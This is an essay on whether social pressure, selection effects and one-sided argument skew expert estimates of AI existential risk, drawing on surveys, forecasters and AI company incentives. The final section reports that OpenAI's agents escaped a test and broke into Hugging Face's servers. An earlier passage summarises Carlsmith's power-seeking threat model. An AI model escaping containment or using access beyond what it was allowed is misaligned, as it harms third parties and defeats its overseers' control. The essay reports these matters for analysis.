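# Social pressure and one-sided arguments as sources of bias in estimates of AI existential risk

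## What is being estimated, and what counts as bias

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems will wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future. Among people who study AI, build it or write about it, estimates of the probability range from below one in ten thousand to above 95%. There are no past cases from which to calculate it. Many people on each side think those on the other side are influenced more by the people around them than by the arguments. Sceptics, whose estimates are low, point to social circles in which alarm is the norm, while the concerned, whose estimates are high, point to companies and laboratories whose staff would lose a great deal if the alarm were justified.

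### What a P(doom) figure means

Such an estimate is usually called P(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists the estimates of some well-known people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the danger, puts it above 95%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts it at 10–25%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, puts it below 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, puts it at 10–20%, but told CNN that anyone who gives such a number "is really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, complains that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is true, because the figure measures how strongly someone believes something,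 and a belief can be reasonable or unreasonable without frequency data to support it.

In practice, two people who agree about everything can still give different figures because they have different events in mind. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). That same week, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Readers can't tell from these statements which of the two is more worried, because Christiano gave no number and humanity could lose control without dying out.

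Retellings can also change the deadline in a forecast. Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036, but the L.A. Times' own summary changed it to "this decade", and Shendruk's retelling changed it to "by 2030".

P(doom) also depends on how people are expected to respond to the danger. Someone who gives catastrophe a 40% chance if companies go ahead unchecked, but thinks it 90% likely that governments will step in and remove the danger, has an overall P(doom) of 4%. A low figure can therefore rest on the expectation that other people will be alarmed enough to act. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked a lecture audience at Harvard for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment if AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Before the lecture, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. AI researchers who had answered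 a similar question in 2023, without that condition, had a median of 5%. Kestin and Soares name the added condition as one likely reason for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, answer bands instead of free numbers, and more than two years of AI progress. There is no way to tell how much each contributed.

### What researchers and forecasters answer

The 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The newest round dates from December 2024, but its results appeared only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, invitations went to 19,874 addresses, the response rate was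 10%, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents.

The other main source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its 339 experts from industry, academia and policy make regular forecasts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on the May and June 2026 round, which covered catastrophe.

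| Who answered | Event | Deadline and condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, through human inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
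| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI causes the death of over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |

The medians don't show most of the disagreement. When the question set no deadline, the mean answer was 16.2% in 2023 (1,321 people answered that version) and 18.3% in 2024, far above the median both times, because a minority gave very high numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania reports that in December 2024 a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that the experts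 don't have one here. The median doubled between the two rounds, but opinion probably changed less than that. People tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose by only two points. The answers are also nearly two years old, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, since those companies publish less than they used to.

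LEAP's 10% and the researchers' 10% are estimates of different things. LEAP's figure is for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, a much lower threshold than extinction. It excludes futures in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. It also assumes that AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. For the years to 2030 alone, the experts' medians were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

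Alarm is common among experts when the outcome is defined more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts judged that, with business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing such an outcome within five years.

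A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most about AI. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, while malicious use and misuse came first with roughly 10% each. Karanam treats this as a corrective to talk of extinction. The result shows that extinction is not most researchers' main worry, but a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more, day to day, about fraud or lost jobs.

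Views on policy don't reveal a probability either. In the December 2024 survey, 34% of researchers preferred slower AI progress over the next five years and 34% preferred faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That majority could include both someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50%.

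### Complaints about the questionnaires

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from some of the researchers invited to take the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to come from a "doomer" point of view and some told respondents to assume that machines able to outdo humans at every task will one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the questions named no mechanism by which extinction would happen. Others raised the funding of AI Impacts, which ran the survey, as a concern. It has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and now treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

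In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that few people could have joined or stayed away because of the extinction questions, since the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". She adds that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. She also says that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the group had little reason to please anyone.

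This is fairly strong evidence against the suspicion that worried activists flooded the sample. It is weaker evidence against Dietterich's criticism. A leading question influences people who have barely considered a subject at least as much as those who have, so agreement between the two groups does not show that the wording was neutral. However, his point about assumptions does not apply to the three wordings of the extinction question, which refer to AI advances in general and do not tell respondents to assume that such machines will arrive.

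The answers depend on the wording of the question. In 2023, the median probability was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. (AI Impacts gave each version to a different random group, so individual respondents may not have been inconsistent.) The form of the answer may matter far more. Grace discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave their answer as "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that a person who meant one in a million would be more likely to answer 0% or 1% than 5%. That is a fair defence of the median, but even if a repeat of the experiment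 found an effect a thousand times smaller, it would still be far larger than the difference between 5% and 10%. Grace also concedes that the survey cannot separate extinction from disempowerment, and that some respondents seem to have had other disasters in mind.

One early LEAP question was worded so that it in effect asked panellists to predict how other panellists would answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the result as a plain probability. After readers objected, the institute corrected both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

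Asking language models instead of people does not avoid these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, including this debate, so their agreement with the researchers' latest median adds little independent support.

### Who the two sides are

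High estimates are most common in a fairly small group of AI safety researchers, effective altruists, and members of the online rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley is one of the group's older institutions. Its president, Nate Soares, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.

The optimistic communities, where low estimates are the norm, have less in common with one another. They include many AI company staff and investors, part of academic machine learning, and the accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and see attempts to slow it as the greater danger. Employment doesn't reliably predict which community someone belongs to. Hubinger and Amodei both work for a company that sells AI, and Hubinger's estimate is at least a thousand times LeCun's. Academic machine learning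 seems to be about evenly divided. In the December 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

### Quick arguments

Much of the debate between these groups consists of heuristic arguments, which are short, general arguments (such as an analogy, a rule of thumb or a limiting case) that make a conclusion plausible without modelling how it would come about. The concerned often argue that a smarter species displaces a weaker one, as humans have displaced other apes, so machines smarter than humans will displace humans. Sceptics often reply that predictions of the end of the world have always failed.

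Both arguments appeal to people largely because they fit in a sentence and are easy to remember. But the argument from species leaves open whether machines that people design and train would compete with people the way animals compete for territory. It is also unclear from the argument from failed prophecies whether a forecast about a technology now being built belongs with forecasts drawn from scripture.

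### Error and bias

An estimate can be wrong without being biased. A doctor who misreads a blurred scan has made an error, but a doctor who is paid for each operation and recommends surgery whatever the scan shows is biased, even though the advice will be right for every patient who needs surgery. An estimate is biased if it would have come out much the same had the truth been different. For P(doom), "the truth" has to mean the underlying facts, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, rather than whether a catastrophe happens, because a 10% estimate is compatible with either outcome.

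Probability theory makes this exact. Suppose a listener starts out 10% confident that advanced AI will be very hard to control. This starting probability is the *prior*. In the form of *odds* it is 1 to 9, one chance for the claim against nine chances against it. The listener then hears that a researcher has studied the matter and come away alarmed. The weight of that news depends on its *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the researcher would report alarm with probability 80% were control very hard, and 20% were it not, the ratio is 80/20, or 4. New odds are old odds times the likelihood ratio:

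(1 to 9) × 4 = 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

Now suppose the researcher's friends and employer would react badly to a reassuring report, so that the researcher would report alarm with probability 80% either way. The ratio falls to 1, and the listener's estimate stays at 10%. Most real cases would lie in between. If the pressure raised the chance of a false alarm only to 60%, the ratio would be 4/3, and the listener's estimate would rise to about 13%.

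The same calculation applies to a company scientist who would call AI safe whatever the facts were. In both cases, a listener who learns of the pressure goes back to an estimate of 10% and has no reason to go further, because a witness's bias makes the testimony uninformative but is not evidence that the opposite is true.

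## The case that social pressure and selection push estimates too high

Some sceptics think that much of the testimony behind high estimates is uninformative because the people who give it would have ended up alarmed whatever the facts were. They blame social pressure, meaning what a person stands to gain or lose by expressing a view, and selection effects, in which the people and arguments a listener encounters differ systematically from those the listener never encounters.

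Nuño Sempere (2023) made this case from inside the community he was criticising, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*. He belongs to the forecasting group Samotsvety and had been involved in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people. Estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070 made him uneasy, and he thought a figure of 70% or more within our lifetimes was probably wrong. He still called the risk important and put it at about 10%, which is at least as high as the median answer in the recent surveys of AI researchers.

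Sempere also gave a 40% chance that advanced AI systems able to seek power would become possible and affordable by 2070. His two figures imply that such systems, if they arrived, would have about a 25% chance of leading to catastrophe. Much of the gap between him and someone at 80% is therefore a disagreement about timing. AI has advanced quickly since 2023. Someone who kept his 25% but now thought the technology 90% likely to arrive by 2070 would reach an estimate above 20%, without changing their view of social pressure or selection.

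### A shortage of professional sceptics

A small and able community has put years into arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and Sempere knew of no community that had put the same effort into arguments against. Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that the field is old enough for a lot of effort to have gone into both sides. Sempere answered that no institute for machine intelligence scepticism pays anyone to argue that MIRI is wrong. (Bensinger pointed in turn to a list he had published of reasons to worry less.)

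Other members of Samotsvety compared the situation to Christian apologetics, the defence of the faith by argument. Many more people work full-time as apologists than as their opponents. The apologists have replies ready for common objections, and most of their opponents have never heard the apologists' best points. A fair-minded newcomer would find one side much better prepared and could easily take that as a sign that it was right. The forecasters thought Marxists and libertarians feel they are winning for the same reason. They also mentioned Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of the existence of God, which take some work to understand and more work to refute.

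Selection can push estimates too high even when everyone behaves well. A person who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million will seldom spend a career saying so. The forecasters had in mind neuroscientists who doubted that larger networks would produce the relevant abilities, engineers who thought progress was slow, and policy specialists who expected things to turn out safe by default. If pressed for their reasons on the spot, these people would probably give weak ones that those worried about AI risk could answer. They might do much better if they worked on their arguments for years, but they leave the debate, so nobody writes the best sceptical case.

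The neuroscientists and engineers in that example now look mistaken, since larger models went on to do much of what they doubted. When people leave a debate early, the debate loses bad objections as well as good ones, and an outsider can't tell which kind it lost just from knowing that they left.

The comparison undermines a believer's impression that the merits clearly favour their own side, because a believer would have that impression whether or not it was true. Samotsvety's members did not claim that the comparison refutes anything. Defenders of evolution once built up a large archive of replies to creationists, and they were right. The same suspicion would also fall on any new scientific theory while it had few supporters.

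### The argument filter

Sempere had heard keen advocates say that each newcomer rejects their account of AI risk for a different reason, and that they can convince each one, but only by talking to them individually. He thought these one-on-one conversations helped determine the result, because a newcomer with one or two objections faces a whole community's stock of replies, and nobody ever weighs all the objections together.

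The economist Philip Trammell described the mechanism in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*. A person comes across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and hears a first round of arguments. How strong the arguments seem depends on their actual strength plus a random error that differs from person to person. People who find them too weak leave, while the rest stay, raise their remaining objections and hear a second round in reply. After several rounds most of the people left are believers, because only those persuaded by the earlier arguments heard the later ones.

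The effect is large even if each step convinces most people. Suppose the case for a claim has five steps and 80% of people accept each step, regardless of what they think of the others. The share who accept the whole case is 0.8⁵, or 33%, which is about 328 of every 1,000 people who start.

| Step | People who hear it | People who reject it and leave | Share of those hearing it who end up believers |
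|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 33% |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 41% |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 51% |
| 4 | 512 | 102 | 64% |
| 5 | 410 | 82 | 80% |

At the end there are 328 believers and 672 sceptics. A believer who looks only at people who know the case through the fifth step will find that four out of five agree, although about two thirds of the original crowd did not.

Trammell also argues that believers can feel very secure even when they are outnumbered, because most people find their answer to each sceptic convincing. If a pollster asked all 1,000 people about the third step, 800 would say that a sceptic who rejected it was wrong. The same is true of every other sceptic and the step they rejected. Each objection therefore loses by four to one, even though sceptics outnumber believers by two to one on the conclusion.

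The arithmetic depends on people judging each step independently. If the same 800 people accepted all five steps, 80% would accept the conclusion. Real audiences probably fall between these two cases, because people with a taste for speculative argument are more likely to accept each step.

The table would also look the same whether the claim was true or false. If all five steps are true and people judge each one correctly 80% of the time, the 672 sceptics are wrong, but if the third step is false and 80% of those who hear it accept it, the 328 believers are wrong. A reader who reposted Trammell's argument added that in fields where a few exceptional people make most of the progress, a small group with an extreme view may have understood something early, and that from outside it looks much like a group misled by a filter.

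How much of this applies to AI depends on whether the case for catastrophe is a chain. Many people concerned about AI risk think catastrophe could happen in many separate ways, so refuting one would not remove the danger. Sempere was unsure, but thought the case was more like a chain than not.

### Friends, workshops and the Bay Area

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the case into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. The first steps are that, by 2070, it becomes feasible to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation (65%), and that there are strong incentives to build it (80%). The third is that building safe versions is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive (40%). The last three are that some of the unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%),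 that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%), and that this loss is an existential catastrophe (95%). Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2070. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith acknowledged that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues who were "*heavily* selected for being concerned" about it. He expected this to affect his thinking in ways that were unrelated to the truth and hard to correct. In a footnote, he added that he was selected in the same way, since he had chosen to write the report and to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety. He also said that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind, so the people around him could have influenced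 it considerably.

Carlsmith's admission is good evidence that the selection exists, because he had nothing to gain from making it, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. He also wrote that he had tried, roughly, to allow for the effect in his probabilities, so a reader who lowers his 5% for the same reason may be correcting for it twice. Some effective altruists with estimates near 5% also say they started with a higher figure and lowered it because of worries like Sempere's.

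*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes the same closeness across the field as a whole. Researchers in London and the Bay Area work together and, in some circles, live with and date only one another. Most organisations in the field turn to donors with ties to effective altruism for funding. The largest of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so relying on its money does not prevent all criticism of the field.

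Transformer also quotes a group of researchers who fear that studies of scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims, may repeat the mistakes of research on ape language fifty years ago. Most of the papers come from overlapping authors in a close community that already expected dangerous AI soon, and they may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Sempere (2025) similarly complained on Bluesky that some people badly want particular accounts of the danger to be right and bend the evidence to fit.

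Sempere noticed that people who move to the Bay Area often come to think AI risk is higher. He suspected that leaders there treat arguments for high risk and the early arrival of advanced AI as the rational ones, which rewards newcomers for being persuaded and for finding more arguments in the same direction. But many of the people who build and test the most advanced systems also live there, so newcomers might become more worried because they learn something. People who are already becoming worried are also more likely to move there. The observation fits all three explanations, and Sempere gave no figures that would separate them.

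He had more direct experience of workshops. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley organisation that taught reasoning skills, ran ESPR until 2019, and he was disturbed by how much the camp cut young people off from their normal lives. Isolation, he wrote, makes people more open to strange new ideas "whether they are right or wrong". If so, someone is about as likely to come home from a workshop worried about AI whether or not the worry is justified (a likelihood ratio close to 1), and that person's worry should not change anyone else's estimate.

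Sempere also quoted a co-founder who had left CFAR as saying that the workshops had a mostly hidden aim of frightening people about AI and perhaps recruiting them to projects like MIRI's. But Bensinger attended two CFAR workshops and found neither dishonest, and an ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had separated from CFAR after 2019 and tried to correct such problems. Sempere did not expect his experience to generalise. In *All of NunoSempere's Comments + Replies*, he objects that one retelling of the story was more alarming than what he had written.

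### Reports of pressure

Sempere gave a small example of pressure in his own circle. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that Carlsmith's method is biased because multiplying many probabilities tends to give too low a number. Sempere thought this might be right and wanted to give it some weight, but he felt that the people around him expected him to treat the matter as settled because Soares had already dealt with it in a blog post.

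One sceptic in the effective altruism movement reports massive social pressure to take the arguments for doom seriously. This person believes it is not uncommon for someone who privately thinks the subject is nonsense to say in company that nobody can predict what superintelligence will do, but that the chance of disaster is worryingly high. Another member replied that sceptics may well soften their views inside the movement while believers soften theirs outside it. People at either end of a range tend to feel that others treat them unfairly. For example, if most of a group wants a minimum wage of $15, the members who want $0 and those who want $40 will both feel pressure to moderate.

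A third participant, who leans sceptical and has often written against the movement's usual views on AI, reports feeling little pressure. He complains that people have mostly ignored his arguments. Someone pointed out that his probabilities are close to the movement's median, unlike those of members who put extinction in the next ten years at about one in a million. He replied that he departs from the majority in other ways that should count as much. For instance, he would accept some added risk for faster AI progress, and he is largely comfortable with humans losing power to AI.

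These accounts come from a few volunteers in online discussions, so we can't tell from them how common the pressure is. But the third fits the comparison with apologetics, because a community that ignores its critics can become one-sided without pressuring any of them.

Concern about AI risk can also give people a sense of meaning. One superforecaster argued that stories of damnation and salvation have always done this, and that if the concerned are right, they are among the most important people in history. The superforecaster added that the sceptical forecasters had much less at stake, since they would lose little by moving from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. The motive is real enough, but it does not favour the highest estimates. Someone who helps to remove a 10% chance of extinction has done something enormously important, while someone who thinks doom is 95% likely mostly expects to fail. A wish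 to matter would therefore better explain why people refuse to go below 1% than why some go above 90%.

People can also keep a strong view without being rewarded for it. Sigal Samuel, a journalist trained in philosophy, writes in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* that it was oddly hard to hold both the alarmed and the reassuring accounts of AI in mind at once. She describes each as a complete picture whose assumptions, evidence and values supported one another, and says a weak part was hard to spot from the outside. Because this applies to both accounts, it helps explain why people on either side seldom change their minds, but it does not show that the alarmed side in particular should.

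### Probabilities too weak for policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more radical objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), arguing that no one has a sound basis for any particular number. A forecaster can base a probability on past cases, as car insurers do, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. A forecaster can also derive one from a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, since they know how often small ones strike and can work out how often large ones will. No such theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, the median estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was still 3% among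 the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

A good track record does not help either, in their view. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates every danger less likely than that. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly. With a floor of ε, the better forecaster's average advantage under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to score forecasts, is of the order of ε². Random variation in an average of N scores shrinks only as 1/√N, so N has to be of the order of 1/ε⁴ before the advantage shows. For a floor of 1%, that is about a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, the advantage is of the order of ε³, and about a trillion forecasts are needed.

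These enormous figures come from the design of the test. The calculation assumes that the forecasters answer different questions, and the floor makes no difference on almost all of them. A test made up only of long shots would expose a large overestimate fairly quickly. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, the forecasts were very probably too high. If they had been right, about five events would have been expected, and the chance of none would have been below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger argument is that such a test could not establish whether skill with long shots in politics or finance carries over to AI.

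They then list reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Within AI safety, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, and Sempere has also said that people interested in existential risk are more likely to take part in forecasts about it. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, count forecasting among the main ways the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas, along with career advice, web forums, research papers and prize competitions.

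Another reason on the list is weaker. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited, so Narayanan and Kapoor say that an unsure forecaster will report a number from the high end of their range. But someone evenly split between 1% and one in a million should say about 0.5%, the average of the two, so an answer near the top of the range is justified in that case.

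In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that there are also reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. They leave these out because high estimates are being used to justify limits on people's freedom, and they think the burden of proof lies with those who want the limits. That rule is defensible for governments, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the estimates are too high, since a list of only upward biases is one-sided evidence. If the right number is unknowable, nobody can be sure that the usual estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this when they write that even the superforecasters' figures "may be vast overestimates" but that no one can be sure.

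Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose measures that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development. Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can be useful for policy. One reason, which Carlsmith had already given, is that people's actions amount to bets about the future whether or not they write down a forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a bet themselves when they say that restrictions on AI would probably increase existential risk. That judgment also concerns an unprecedented event and has no past cases or established theory behind it.

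In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that how fast people and organisations change will limit AI's effects on society more than the technology will. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

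The 2026 essay also announces STABL, a non-profit research organisation. One of its first subjects is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate the research that produces better AI systems. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on it, and Kapoor and colleagues say they take it seriously. They think most existing tests are misleading because they use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers, and they plan to repeat the exercise with newer models. An organisation whose job is to test such forecasts is close to what Sempere found missing in 2023, although its founders have not set out to show that the risk is small.

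## The case that optimistic communities push estimates too low

One critic of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay complained that it listed only upward biases, and asked why they wanted policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but not policies that help even if it is high. A list of biases in one direction can move an estimate a long way, even if the reader learns nothing new about AI. Suppose a reader starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and halves the odds for each of three upward biases. The odds fall to 1 to 72, or 1.4%. Doubling the odds for each of three downward biases would instead raise the estimate to 47%.

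Downward pressures are easy to find in the optimistic communities, especially in the companies that build advanced AI.

### Pay and equity

Many people who build advanced AI own part of the company they work for. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026), its roughly 5,300 employees, not counting the founders, held shares and options worth about $232 billion, or nearly $44 million each on average. Early employees hold far more than recent ones, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* cites an estimate that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested shares, which they would keep if they left. For comparison, Coefficient Giving's $205 million in AI grants since January 2024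 is less than five times the average Anthropic employee's holding.

Employees who own equity can lose money by concluding that the risk is high. An engineer who decides that the work has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe may feel obliged to resign, and would then lose any unvested shares. The engineer would bear that whole loss, while one resignation would reduce the risk to humanity by very little. Concluding that the risk is 1% is much more comfortable. The incentive also continued after the share sale. Employees could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day and another 35% after the next set of results, so more than half of what they owned still depended on the later share price.

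Planning to donate the money does not remove this incentive. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic adds to its employees' donations of shares and that its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. But people who plan to give the money away can do more good if the shares rise, so they have a respectable reason to want the company to succeed.

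### Who joins and who stays

A company can also become more optimistic even if none of its employees do. People who think advanced AI will probably kill everyone rarely apply for jobs building it, and employees who come to think so are more likely to leave.

Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified for such a job and half of them are worried about catastrophe. If 60% of the unworried and 20% of the worried would accept an offer, the company ends up with 300 unworried engineers and 100 worried ones. If 5% of the unworried and 20% of the worried then resign each year, 232 unworried and 33 worried engineers remain after five years. The staff is now 88% unworried, compared with 50% of the qualified engineers. As with the argument filter, the agreement that reassures a member of such a group mostly reflects who joined and who left.

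OpenAI has lost many of its safety staff, including some who went on to found Anthropic. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes further losses in 2024, when the company disbanded the team working on how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, and its heads of alignment and safety left within a few months of each other. Some people give up safety work for other reasons, though. The official in the headline stayed at OpenAI and moved to a healthcare project.

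Many of those who left OpenAI went to other AI companies, so the industry lost fewer worried people than OpenAI did. Anthropic in particular attracts people who think AI is dangerous and want careful people to build it, which tends to select for those who find the risk of building it acceptable. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, no longer found it acceptable. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he feared competition could push even a careful company into accepting greater risks, though he did not think Anthropic was cutting corners on safety.

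A group with few worried members can also settle for short answers to worries about AI. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collects many of these answers, including that superintelligent machines were hundreds of years away, that engineers would fix problems as they appeared, and that other dangers deserved attention first. The first answer looks less plausible now than it did, and it was always convenient for people who wanted to keep building. However, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort the arguments by the kind of mistake they think each one makes, so their catalogue is itself one-sided evidence. They also concede that they cannot tell whether any particular sceptic has a hidden motive.

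### The dismissals at OpenAI

Worried employees who stay can still speak up if the consequences for them are not too severe. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, was the main technical contact. About two months later, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

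Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI said they feared that the way the company had handled and described their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, according to Chan (2026), *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

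*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a later account in Hindustan Times, reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. The company's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak says a manager told him only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni denies leaking company secrets, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says it found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach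 of trust"*.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking even if OpenAI had good reasons for them, because people decide whether to speak based on what they fear will happen. An employee's silence would then be weaker evidence that they are content. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that an employee is worried, and that unworried employees never raise an alarm. If 70% of worried employees would speak publicly, an employee's silence lowers the chance that they are worried to 23%. If fear reduces the share who would speak to 20%, silence lowers that chance only to 44%.

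Some evidence suggests that stating a high estimate at OpenAI was fairly safe before October. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes earlier public posts by the three. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%, and Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The three say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July about controlling the pace of AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*.

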